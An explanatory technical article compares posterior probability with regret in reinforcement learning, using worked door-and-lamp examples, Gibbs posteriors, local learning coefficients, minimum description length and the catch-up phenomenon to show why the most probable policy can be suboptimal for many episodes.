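# Posterior probability and regret: why the most probable policy need not be the best one

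## What do posterior mass and regret measure?

In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a probability distribution over hypotheses, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, the hypotheses can be policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action for each observation. They can also be models of the environment, from which the learner works out a policy. In both cases, one can rank policies by their posterior probability or by their regret, which is the reward lost by following them instead of the best policy. With enough data, both rankings usually put the same policy first. But they measure different quantities, and when data are limited they can put different policies first.

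### Regret of a policy, of a learner and of a forecaster

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, with a prize worth 1 behind one of them. A lamp shows red when the prize is on the left and green when it is on the right. Each episode, or complete run of the task, consists of one choice, and the lamp is red in 80% of episodes. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, though in longer tasks later rewards are usually discounted. A policy that follows the lamp has an expected return of 1, one that always goes left gets 0.8, and one that tosses a coin gets 0.5.

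The regret G(w) of the policy with parameters w is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's own, so these three policies have regrets of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, with "best achievable" meaning the best within the family of policies under study. They assume that the family contains an optimal policy. This assumption matters because always going left would have zero regret in a family without the lamp-following policy.

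A learner rarely knows G(w) and has to estimate it from n episodes, which gives the empirical regret, G_n(w). The episodes may come from some other policy. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by importance sampling, which multiplies the regret of each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the candidate policy, divided by their probability under the policy that took them. For example, suppose that ten episodes of coin tossing give eight reds and two greens, with the choices split evenly between the doors in each colour. When the learner evaluates the always-left policy, each left choice gets weight 1/0.5 = 2 and each right choice gets weight 0. The only failure among the left choices is one green episode, so the estimate is 2/10 = 0.2, which is correct. The learner doesn't need to know how the environment works, because the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio,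 but its data must include the relevant actions. If it goes left in all ten episodes, it can't tell what is behind the right-hand door when the lamp is green, unless it already knows where the prize must be.

Cumulative regret is the sum of a learner's regret over all the rounds in which it acts, during which its policy can change. A learner that tosses a coin for fifty episodes and follows the lamp for the next fifty has an expected cumulative regret of 25. A learner that goes left in all hundred episodes has 20, although it finishes with the worse policy. Bayesian regret is the average of this sum over environments drawn from the learner's prior.

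Regret is also defined for forecasting, where the forecaster makes predictions but takes no actions. In each round the forecaster states a probability for the next observation and incurs the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor available. This regret can be small while the regret of a policy is large. Someone may forecast the colour of the lamp as well as anyone could and still lose 0.2 per episode by going left every time.

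### Prior, evidence and free energy

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gives to the data, and then divides each product by their total. That total is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and is called the marginal likelihood or evidence. The free energy is minus its logarithm, so low free energy means high evidence.

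Suppose a lamp is red 80% of the time under one hypothesis and 50% of the time under another. The hypotheses have equal priors, and the lamp shows red twice. The likelihoods are 0.64 and 0.25, and the evidence is their average, 0.445. The free energy is the negative natural logarithm of the evidence, 0.81, and the posterior probability of the 80% hypothesis is 0.32/0.445, or about 0.72. A forecaster who averages over the hypotheses gives the first red lamp a probability of 0.65 and the second 0.685. The log losses are 0.43 and 0.38, which also sum to 0.81. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) derives the general identity. The loss in each round is the logarithm of a ratio between successive normalising constants, and all of them except the last cancel in the sum. The 80% hypothesis would have had a total loss of 0.45, so the forecaster's regret is 0.36.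 For forecasts under log loss, free energy and regret differ only by the loss of the comparator, which here is the 80% hypothesis. No such identity converts a free energy into G(w), the regret of a policy that acts.

To get a posterior over policies, one puts an exponential of the empirical regret where the likelihood was. The weight of a policy becomes

φ(w) · exp(−nβG_n(w)),

where φ is the prior and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly observed regret counts against it. This is a Gibbs posterior. Elliott and colleagues define the evidence of a region of parameters as the integral of this weight over the region, and the region's free energy as minus the logarithm of that integral. Dividing the region's evidence by the evidence of the whole space gives its posterior mass. A region whose free energy is lower by 1 holds about 2.7 times the mass.

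When the parameters are continuous, only regions can have nonzero mass. A single point has only a density, which depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a policy goes left with probability p, and the posterior density over p is 3p², which peaks at p = 1. If we instead describe the same policies by the log-odds of going left, as a neural network typically would, the density becomes proportional to p³(1 − p), which peaks at p = 3/4. The change of coordinates moves the "most probable policy" without changing the posterior distribution. The mass on policies with p above 0.9 is 0.271 in both descriptions. A claim about the most probable policy therefore needs either a discrete set of policies or a stated region around that policy.

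### A posterior over policies or over environments

The literature uses "posterior" for two distributions that are easy to confuse. The policy posterior, described above, has weights that depend on regret. An environment posterior weights descriptions of the world by how well they predicted the data, without using regret. One then derives a policy from it, for instance by maximising the expected return averaged over those descriptions.

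The environment posterior and the policy posterior can respond very differently to the same event. Suppose the learner thinks the prize either follows the lamp or is always on the left. A run of red episodes with the prize on the left fits both possibilities perfectly, so their probabilities don't change. Then the lamp shows green and the left-hand room is empty. The environment posterior now gives probability 1 to the prize following the lamp, and any sensible policy derived from it changes too. In that same episode, the always-left policy lost 1 and the lamp-following policy would have lost nothing, so with β = 1 the policy posterior's odds in favour of always-left fall only by a factor of 2.7.

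We use the policy posterior to ask whether a policy with higher regret can hold more posterior mass. Deciding whether to follow the policy most likely to be optimal involves the environment posterior. Thompson sampling also uses the environment posterior, drawing an environment from it and acting optimally for that environment. Description length, variational free energy and regret bounds are discussed in connection with both posteriors, and both can concentrate while regret remains.

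### Where the policy posterior comes from

One argument for making probability depend exponentially on reward comes from control theory. Rudolf Kalman found in 1960 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the equations of optimal control match those of optimal estimation. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) extended this correspondence to non-linear and discrete systems through the rule that probability is proportional to exp(−cost). Here the cost is the cost still to come under optimal control, and the probability is that of the future measurements given the present state. The extension covers only control problems whose cost is the sum of a cost for being in a state and a cost for pushing the system away from what it would do by itself.

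In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) builds the rule into a probabilistic model. He adds a binary variable at each time step that marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(reward), then conditions on every step being optimal. The posterior probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, exp(reward) can be a probability only when the reward is not positive. Subtracting the best return can ensure this, and the exponent then contains the negative of a regret.

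In a deterministic environment, the most probable trajectory in Levine's model is the one with the most reward. When outcomes are random, exact inference can favor an action with a lower average reward. For example, a gamble that yields 0 or −10 with equal probability is worth −5 on average, but exact inference gives it a value of log(½ + ½e⁻¹⁰), about −0.69, and so ranks it above a safe action worth −1. Levine identifies this risk-seeking and removes it with a variational approximation. The Gibbs posterior of Elliott and colleagues avoids this particular fault because its exponent contains a policy's average regret over episodes, so the gamble's bad outcomes count in full. They assume the exponential rule, citing Todorov and Levine, and do not derive it.

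*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a different objection to control as inference. It argues that the framework ignores epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove, and that its algorithms can do badly even on simple tasks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) adds that the resulting distributions bear no relation to the true posterior over the environment, and that agents acting on them can need exponential time to solve small problems. Both papers object largely to using one kind of posterior where the task calls for the other. The weight exp(−nβG_n) is still coherent under this objection, but it should not be expected to guide exploration.

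Statistics supplies a more general argument for the exponential. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, ask how to update a prior when the data bear on the hypotheses through a loss and no likelihood is available. Their central requirement is coherence: updating on one observation and then on another must give the same result as updating once on the sum of the two losses. They also require that

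- restricting attention to a subset of hypotheses before the update gives the same result as restricting it afterwards;
- a larger loss on some hypotheses lowers their posterior probability;
- a loss that is the same for every hypothesis leaves the prior alone, and adding a constant to the loss changes nothing.

Together, these conditions imply that the posterior is proportional to prior × exp(−loss). When updates are made in succession, their losses add and the factors by which they change the odds multiply, and a well-behaved function that turns sums into products is an exponential. Bissiri and colleagues prove that this form is unique for sets of three hypotheses, which is enough if the same rule must apply to sets of every size. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the rule is Bayes' theorem.

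The argument does not determine β, because any value above zero gives a coherent update, as *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) notes. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) describe the two extremes in an earlier version of the framework. At zero, the learner keeps its prior whatever it observes, and at very large values, all the mass is on the hypothesis with the least observed loss. In ordinary Bayesian inference the probability model fixes β, but for regret somebody has to choose it, and that choice determines how long the prior matters.

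McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, distinguish belief posteriors, which are conditional beliefs about the world, from decision posteriors, which are randomised rules for choosing. They show that a loss-based posterior is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. To test this, they sum exp(−β × loss) over all possible data and check whether the total is the same for every hypothesis. The door example fails this test. With β = 1, the lamp-following policy has zero loss under either colour, so its total is 2, while always-left has a loss of 1 under green, so its total is 1 + e⁻¹, or about 1.37. A posterior mass of 0.65 on always-left is therefore its weight in a randomised rule for choosing, not a 65% probability that it is the best policy.

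McAlinn and Takanashi's analysis implies that a spread-out policy posterior already contains a preference for staying near the prior, because an agent that cared only about expected return would put all its weight on the policy that looks best. They also reject using the evidence to compare separate models, since adding a data-dependent constant to the loss rescales the evidence without changing the posterior. Regions of one posterior can still be compared, because the constant cancels in the ratio of their masses.

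### Why one would expect agreement

We give the three door policies unequal priors: 0.70 for always-left (which is simple in the sense that it ignores the lamp), 0.25 for the coin and 0.05 for following the lamp. We set β = 1 and assume the regret estimates are exact. The posterior then changes as follows.

| Episodes | Always left (regret 0.2) | Follow the lamp (regret 0) | Toss a coin (regret 0.5) |
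|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.647 | 0.341 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.204 | 0.796 | under 0.001 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | 0.999 | under 0.001 |

Always-left starts with fourteen times the prior probability of the lamp-following policy. That ratio shrinks by a factor of exp(0.2) per episode, so the lamp-following policy becomes the more probable of the two after log(14)/0.2, or about 13, episodes. This number of episodes is the simplest form of a critical sample size. With β = 0.1, it would be about 132.

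The end result does not depend on these numbers. For any fixed, finite set of policies, let Δ be the gap in regret between the best policies and the next best. If the regret estimates converge, then from some n onward each is within Δ/4 of the true regret, and the empirical regret of every other policy exceeds that of the best policies by at least Δ/2. The posterior mass on the other policies, divided by the mass on the best, is then at most the ratio of their priors times exp(−nβΔ/2), which goes to zero as n grows. A prior can delay this result, but can prevent it only by giving the best policies zero probability.

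The argument needs each of its conditions. A continuous family, such as the policies that a neural network can express, has no smallest gap Δ, and a region's share of the mass depends on its volume as well as its regret. If β shrinks as fast as 1/n, the exponent never grows. If the data never include the actions that a better policy would take, the estimates need not converge to anything useful. With an environment posterior, the set of models may also not contain the true environment. Even when every condition holds, we cannot tell from the limit how many episodes the learner will spend with most of its mass on a suboptimal policy.

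## How can a policy with higher regret hold more posterior mass?

In the Gibbs posterior, the penalty for regret grows with every episode, but a policy with enough extra prior mass can hold more posterior mass than one with lower regret for hundreds of episodes. A flat prior over parameters can have the same effect, because it gives more mass to a policy that works for a wider range of parameter values.

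### A prior that favours the simpler policy

Suppose that policy A costs 5 bits under the prior and policy B costs 25 bits. A policy that costs k bits has prior probability 2⁻ᵏ, so A starts at 1/32 and B at about one in 34 million. A learner gets such a prior if it writes each policy as a program and halves the probability for every extra bit of code. A's regret is higher than B's by 0.02 per episode. With β = 1 and exact regret estimates, the odds in favour of A after n episodes are

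2²⁰ · exp(−0.02n).

Other policies may share the posterior, but they don't affect these odds. The odds start at about a million to one and become even when 0.02n equals 20 ln 2, or 13.86, which gives n* = 693 episodes. At 300 episodes A still holds about 2,600 times as much mass as B. At 1,000 episodes B holds about 460 times as much as A. For any two policies in a discrete set,

n* = (log of the prior odds) / (β × regret gap).

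An agent that follows A for the first 693 episodes loses 13.86 more than one that follows B. That difference is the log of the prior odds divided by β, so it doesn't depend on how much worse A is per episode. If A were worse by only 0.002 per episode, B would take 6,931 episodes to overtake A in posterior mass, and an agent that followed A until then would again lose 13.86 more. A slightly worse policy can therefore keep the larger share of the mass for a very long time.

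Noise in real regret estimates moves the switch. If the measured difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.1 in a single episode, its sum over 693 episodes has a standard deviation of 2.6. Dividing 2.6 by 0.02 gives 130, so the switch will typically happen up to 130 episodes early or late.

### The same effect under a flat prior

In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay distinguishes two forms of Occam's razor, the principle that one should not prefer needlessly complex models. The first form is a prior bias against complexity, as in the example above. He cites Patrick and Wallace, who in 1982 compared theories about the geometry of ancient stone circles and set the prior odds by the lengths of computer programs. The second form comes from the evidence and applies even when the prior has no such bias.

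To derive it, take a single parameter w, with a local minimum of regret G₀ at w = 0. Near the minimum, regret rises by ½hw², where h is the curvature. Under a flat prior, the evidence of this region is proportional to

∫ exp(−nβ(G₀ + ½hw²)) dw = exp(−nβG₀) · √(2π/(nβh)).

The first factor is the weight at the minimum and the second is the effective width of the region. The width shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as many episodes halve it. If regret rises in this way along d independent directions, the evidence contains d such widths multiplied together, and their product shrinks as n^(−d/2). A direction along which regret doesn't change contributes its full length however large n is. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy of the region,

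F ≈ nβG₀ + (d/2) log n + C,

where C collects the terms that don't grow with n, namely those from the curvatures, the prior and β. This way of approximating an integral, by a quadratic around the peak of its exponent, is Laplace's method. It improves as n grows, because only parameters close to the minimum keep any appreciable weight.

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived the same penalty for statistical models with a likelihood. Maximum likelihood always selects the largest model available, such as the polynomial of highest degree. To avoid this, Schwarz proposed the rule now called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It subtracts ½k log n from the maximum log-likelihood of a model with k parameters and selects the model with the highest result. Schwarz proved that, for exponential families (a class that includes the normal and binomial distributions),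 the error in the approximation stays bounded as n grows. The prior within each model therefore does not affect the leading terms, as long as its density is bounded and nowhere close to zero.

Selecting the most probable model is the right decision in Schwarz's set-up because he assumes a fixed penalty for guessing wrong. He adds that penalties of varying size lead to the same rule in large samples if they stay between two positive bounds. For policies, the penalty for a wrong guess is the regret of the chosen policy, which could be 0.02 or 0.9, and that difference still matters after a few hundred episodes.

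MacKay writes the evidence as the likelihood of the best fit times an "Occam factor", the volume of parameter space that the posterior occupies divided by the volume that the prior allowed. If the prior is flat over an interval of length √(2π), about 2.5, and h and β are both 1, the Occam factor for one parameter is exactly 1/√n, or 1/10 after 100 episodes and 1/20 after 400. The factor penalises parameters that need fine tuning. MacKay stresses that it does not depend on how much computation a model takes, so a policy is not penalised for being slow to run.

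Now let A and B be two regions of one space with ten such parameters. Regret is sensitive to two of the parameters in A and to all ten in B, and its minimum is again 0.02 higher in A. The Occam factors are 1/n for A and 1/n⁵ for B, so the odds in favour of A are n⁴ · exp(−0.02n). The table compares these odds with those from the first example.

| Episodes | Prior costs of 5 and 25 bits | Flat prior, 2 and 10 sensitive directions |
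|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140,000 to 1 for A | 14 million to 1 for A |
| 300 | 2,600 to 1 for A | 20 million to 1 for A |
| 1,000 | 460 to 1 for B | 2,100 to 1 for A |
| 2,000 | 220 billion to 1 for B | 15,000 to 1 for B |

### When the heavier region changes

Elliott and colleagues give the switching point in a general form. If δG is the regret gap and δλ is the difference between the two regions' local learning coefficients, then with β = 1

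n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, multiplies log n in the free energy. For a quadratic basin it is half the number of sensitive directions, so λ is 1 for A and 5 for B. The ratio δλ/δG is 4/0.02 = 200, and solving the equation numerically gives n* of about 1,460.

The equation has a solution only if δλ/δG is at least e (about 2.7), because n/log n is never less than e for n above 1. With δλ = 4 and a regret gap larger than about 1.5, B would be ahead from the start, at least to leading order.

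The prior penalty and the volume penalty add. If A also had a prior advantage of 20 bits (13.86 nats), the free energies would be equal when 0.02n = 13.86 + 4 log n, at about 2,240 episodes. The prior advantage stays fixed, while the volume advantage grows with n and exceeds it after 32 episodes. MacKay makes the same point about models in general. With enough data, the Occam penalty from the evidence always outweighs the one from the prior.

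The constant C can still move the switch a long way. If the ten parameters range over intervals of length 10 instead of 2.5, each sensitive direction has a smaller Occam factor, and n* rises from 1,460 to about 2,080. A flat prior is therefore not neutral, because widening it penalises the policy with more sensitive parameters. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prior within the two regions can delay or remove a switch.

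They also attach a condition to the formula. Around a minimum that isn't the best one available, such as A's, the fluctuations in the estimated regret have to stay small relative to the rise in true regret. Elliott and colleagues prove this for the best minima, in environments where no possible episode beats the optimal expected return, but one has to check it at other minima. The calculation above avoids the issue by using the true regret.

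### The densest parameter and the heaviest region

Under a flat prior, the posterior density at a parameter is proportional to exp(−nβG_n(w)), so it is highest where empirical regret is lowest. With exact estimates, this parameter is in B. After 300 episodes, the density at the best point of B is e⁶, or about 400, times the density at the best point of A. But A's region has 300⁴, or about 8 billion, times the effective volume, so it holds about 20 million times the mass. A learner that maximises the density therefore picks B, while one that samples from the posterior almost certainly gets A.

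A random draw doesn't land exactly on the minimum, however. In a quadratic basin, each sensitive direction adds 1/(2nβ) to the expected regret of a draw, for a total of λ/(nβ). Elliott and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the average empirical regret within a region. After 100 episodes, draws from B have an average regret 0.05 above B's minimum. Draws from A average 0.01 above A's minimum, or 0.03 above B's, so they are better on average even though B contains the better policy.

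The two averages are equal at 200 episodes (δλ/δG), where the odds in favour of A also peak at about 29 million to one. From 200 to 1,460 episodes, A holds more mass although even a random draw from B would do better on average. How much this matters depends on whether the learner can find the best point of B or can only sample from its region.

### The units of reward

In both examples the switching point depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change how each policy behaves or how the policies rank by regret, but it increases the gap between A and B to 0.2. In the 5-bit and 25-bit example, n* then falls from 693 to 69. After 300 episodes, the odds are 2,600 to 1 for A in the original units and about 10²⁰ to 1 for B in the new ones.

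With the flat prior, n* falls by the same factor, from 1,460 to 146. The formula n*/log n* = δλ/δG gives 90 instead, because it leaves out the curvature, and multiplying the rewards also makes the basins ten times steeper. The formula is therefore best used only for the order of magnitude.

*Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* explains why the scale of the loss affects the posterior but not optimisation. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change its minimiser, but the Gibbs posterior weighs the loss against a prior that isn't rescaled with it. McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that, without a likelihood to fix this scale, the inverse temperature is part of the decision problem's specification and needs its own justification.

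### Choosing β

Dividing β by 10 cancels the effect of multiplying rewards by 10. β determines how much additional reward is needed to offset a difference in prior probability. At β = 1, offsetting A's 20-bit advantage takes 13.86 units of total return, and at β = 0.1 it takes 138.6. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

Rescaling returns so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1 removes the dependence on units, but the result then depends on the worst outcome in the environment. If someone adds a cliff that makes the range of returns ten times as wide, the rescaled gap between A and B is 0.002 and the switch takes 6,931 episodes, even though neither A nor B ever goes near the cliff.

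If regret estimates were exact, a very large β would put B ahead of A almost at once. When estimates are noisy, a very large β also lets chance differences outweigh the prior penalty, which delays B but also holds back policies that only look better by chance. There can be as many as 2²⁵, or about 34 million, 25-bit policies. Suppose they all have the same true regret as A, and their measured differences from A are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1 per episode. After 300 episodes, the one with the most favorable noise will look better than A by about 0.03 per episode, which is more than B's real advantage. Its apparent gain is 9.6 in total, so A's prior advantage of 13.86 keeps A ahead at β = 1 but not at β = 10.

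Statisticians usually call β the learning rate and have proposed several ways to set it, some of which infer it from data set aside for the purpose. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four methods on misspecified regression models. The first minimises the accumulated prediction loss, and the second matches the information expected from an ordinary Bayesian update. The third matches the spread of a bootstrap, which re-estimates the parameters under random reweightings of the data. The fourth adjusts the rate until 95% intervals contain the target value 95% of the time. Wu and Martin judged the methods mainly by the accuracy of such intervals, and the fourth tended to do best.

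None of these targets is the regret of the policy that ends up with the most mass. Even the spread is difficult to get right. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) notes that a single rate can match the posterior's spread to the true sampling variation in every direction only if the noise in the loss gradient is proportional to the curvature. According to *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026), the right rate depends on which quantity one wants to estimate. A rate β that gives the correct spread within region A may therefore give the wrong odds between A and B.

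Fine-tuning a language model involves a similar choice. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from a reference model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the optimum of many such objectives as a Gibbs posterior over the answers to a prompt, with the reference model as the prior. The paper's β is a temperature that divides the reward, so it is the inverse of β here. Suppose the reference model makes one answer 100 times as probable as another that earns 0.5 more reward. In the posterior, the better answer is about 1.5 times as probable as the worse one at a temperature of 0.1, but the worse one is about 8 times as probable at 0.2. The exponent in this posterior contains no n, so if the temperature and the reference model stay fixed, further training towards the same optimum doesn't change which answer has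 more posterior mass.

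## Does the shortest description pick the policy with the least regret?

Suppose policy A takes 5 bits to describe and policy B takes 25. The prior favors A because it gives longer descriptions lower probability. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, also takes description length into account, selecting the hypothesis that gives the shortest joint code for itself and the data. That hypothesis also has the highest posterior probability, so MDL keeps choosing A for the first 693 episodes although B has less regret. A learner that relies on a single hypothesis can also lose far more than one that averages over the whole posterior.

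### The two-part code

A two-part code first states a hypothesis H and then states the data D with the help of H. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality holds: the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1. Code lengths therefore behave like probabilities, and an event of probability p gets a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H) = −log₂ [P(H) · P(D|H)].

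The product in the brackets is proportional to the posterior probability of H, with the same constant for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis has the shortest code.

Suppose it takes 1 bit to state that a lamp is red half the time and 4 bits to state that it is red 80% of the time. After ten episodes with eight reds, describing the hypothesis and the data together takes 11 bits under the first hypothesis and 11.2 under the second. After twenty episodes with sixteen reds, the totals are 21 and 18.4, so the second hypothesis now gives the shorter description.

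Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, use this equivalence but note that some people would not call the result MDL in the strict sense, because MDL often comes with a particular prior. A more efficient code can also save bits by assigning no codewords to data that would have led to a different hypothesis.

For policies, the second part of the length comes from the observed regret. With β = 1, a policy of k bits has a total length of k + nG_n/ln 2. After 300 episodes, A's total is 11.3 bits shorter than B's, which is equivalent to odds of 2,600 to 1 in A's favor. The totals are in bits only by convention, because the second part depends on β and the units of reward.

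### What averaging costs

Instead of choosing one hypothesis, a forecaster can predict with the Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses by their posterior probability. Let μ be any hypothesis with prior probability w. The mixture ξ gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ (prior of ν) · ν(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

because the sum contains μ's own term and the others can't be negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

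−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w).

The log losses of successive predictions add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The mixture assigns every sequence at least w times the probability that μ assigns it, where w is μ's prior weight. The mixture's cumulative regret against μ is therefore at most ln(1/w) on every sequence, whether or not μ is true. If μ has a 20-bit description, so that w is 2^−20, the regret is at most 20 bits, or 13.86 nats, over any number of rounds.

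If μ generated the data, a theorem that Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 also limits how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones. The squared differences between them, summed over all outcomes and rounds, have an expected total that is also at most ln(1/w). For a 20-bit hypothesis, ln(1/w) is 13.86, so the expected number of rounds in which the mixture is off by more than 0.1 is at most 13.86/0.01, or 1,386.

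### What following one hypothesis costs

Poland and Hutter ask how well a forecaster does if it uses MDL instead of the mixture. They assume a countable set of hypotheses that contains the true one, and they allow each observation to depend on all earlier ones. In static MDL, the forecaster predicts with only the most probable hypothesis. In dynamic MDL, it finds the best hypothesis separately for each possible next observation and compares the resulting code lengths. The table gives their bounds on the expected total squared error.

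| Predictor | Bound | True hypothesis of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.86 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1 | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million |
| Dynamic MDL without rescaling | 8/w | 8.4 million |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |

Under log loss, the rescaled dynamic predictor has the same bound as in the table, but static MDL has none. Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands tails, with equal priors, and is in fact fair. If the first toss is tails, the always-tails hypothesis becomes more probable. Static MDL then gives heads a probability of zero, so its expected log loss is infinite. The mixture's regret on the same coin is at most ln 2.

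The door example shows where the gap between ln(1/w) and 1/w comes from. Suppose each hypothesis fixes the prize's location in every episode, and the agent sees both rooms after choosing. If the agent follows the most probable remaining hypothesis, each loss refutes that hypothesis. Every hypothesis refuted this way had at least as much prior probability as the true one, and at most 1/w − 1 others can have that much. If w = 2⁻²⁰, the agent can therefore lose up to 1,048,575 prizes. An agent that instead chooses the door more likely to hide the prize, according to the whole posterior, loses at most 20. Each loss refutes hypotheses with at least half of the remaining prior mass, and that mass can't fall below 2⁻²⁰ because the true hypothesis is never refuted.

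An example from Poland and Hutter shows that the larger number is not just a weakness of the proof. In the doors setting, suppose there are 2²⁰ hypotheses with equal priors. Under one, the prize is always on the left. Under each of the others, it moves to the right for good in a different episode. The prize in fact never moves. The surviving hypotheses remain tied, so an agent that breaks ties in favour of the earliest move goes right every time and loses over a million prizes. An agent that follows the majority of the posterior mass loses at most one. When used for forecasting, rescaled dynamic MDL gives each door a probability of ½ throughout and so loses one bit per episode, whereas the mixture loses 20 bits in total.

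A large total error is not always so harmful. In another of their examples, the candidates are a fair coin and biased coins whose biases approach zero. With 2²⁰ equally probable coins, the total squared error of static MDL is at least about 12,000, but the individual errors shrink roughly as 1/n for an extremely long time. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice, but they consider the first example critical. For independent observations, they cite results that guarantee a rapidly falling error if the prior probabilities, each raised to some power below 1, sum to at most 1. Equal priors over many hypotheses violate that condition.

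The difference matters because static MDL is close to common practice in machine learning. Poland and Hutter point out that training one neural network with a penalty against overfitting, then predicting with that network alone, amounts to an approximate search for the shortest two-part code. They extend their bounds to other bounded losses, but the factor 1/w remains.

### Early losses stay in the evidence

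The identity between total log loss and the probability of a sequence also applies inside a single model with unknown parameters. The marginal likelihood of n observations satisfies

−log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where each term is the loss from predicting one observation with the parameters learned from those before it. The evidence therefore scores a model on its whole history, including the first predictions, which it made with little more than its prior.

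*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) illustrates the consequence with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the character before it, and the other from the two characters before it. The second model can eventually predict better, but it has many more probabilities to learn: 125,000 for an alphabet of 50 characters, compared with 2,500 for the first model.

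The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of some 40,000 bits. The complex model predicts better after that, but its total loss doesn't fall below the simpler model's until about character 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, the simpler model makes worse predictions but holds nearly all the posterior mass. The mixture of the two therefore predicts much as the simpler model does, and loses about 0.19 bits per character more than the complex model. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon.

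None of this contradicts the bound on the mixture. With equal priors, the mixture's total loss is always within one bit of the better model's total. But a forecaster who changed models at character 100,000 would have lost 40,000 fewer bits than either model, and the bound doesn't cover that comparison.

The same happens with regions of policies, because each episode raises a region's free energy by β times the average regret of a policy drawn from it. This is why, in the flat-prior example, A has more mass than B between episodes 200 and 1,460, even though policies drawn from B are already better.

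Van Erven and colleagues propose the switch distribution as a remedy. It puts the prior on sequences of models and the times of switching between them, and its posterior indicates which model predicts best at the current sample size. The switch distribution starts to behave like the complex model on the novel almost as soon as that model becomes better. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of observations times the number of models.

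Van Erven and colleagues also argue that a Bayesian who believed the original prior would have to consider the result practically impossible. For any two distributions P and Q, the probability under P that Q predicts better by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. If P is the ordinary mixture and Q the switch distribution, a gain of 40,000 bits has a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Some Bayesians replied that the models or priors were bad and should be replaced with better ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but answer that correct priors may be impossible to obtain and that people work with wrong models all the time. On either view, the models' posterior probabilities at character 200,000 are a poor guide to which model will predict the next page better.

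*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) makes a related case against using the evidence to choose between trained models. It argues that the evidence measures how probable the data were under the prior, which is only loosely related to how well the model will predict after training. For example, making a flat prior ten times as wide for each of five parameters lowers a model's evidence by a factor of 100,000 but hardly changes its predictions once there are enough data to estimate the parameters precisely. The paper finds that for neural network architectures, the evidence and predictive performance can even be negatively correlated.

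The paper finds that a conditional marginal likelihood tracks generalisation better over a range of data sizes. It leaves the first terms out of the running sum and scores only the later predictions. In the *Dorian Gray* example, leaving out the first 100,000 characters would favour the complex model from then on. However, someone has to choose how many terms to leave out, and the result no longer corresponds to the posterior mass under the original prior.

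### Why a simple policy need not be short

The first part of a two-part code has to round continuous parameters. If the loss per observation rises quadratically around the best value, a rounding step of about 1/√n is fine enough, because finer steps shorten the encoded data only slightly. Stating one parameter to that precision takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 6.6 bits when n is 10,000. This is equivalent to the BIC's penalty per parameter.

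Neural networks are singular models, which means that around some solutions the loss doesn't rise quadratically in every direction. If it rises as the fourth power of the distance, the parameter can be encoded in steps of n^(−1/4), which takes 3.3 bits instead of 6.6. A direction in which the loss doesn't change needs no bits. Counting parameters therefore gives the wrong code length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that, for singular models, there is a two-part code whose excess length for large n depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC). The paper uses this result to connect practical methods of compressing neural networks with estimates of the LLC.

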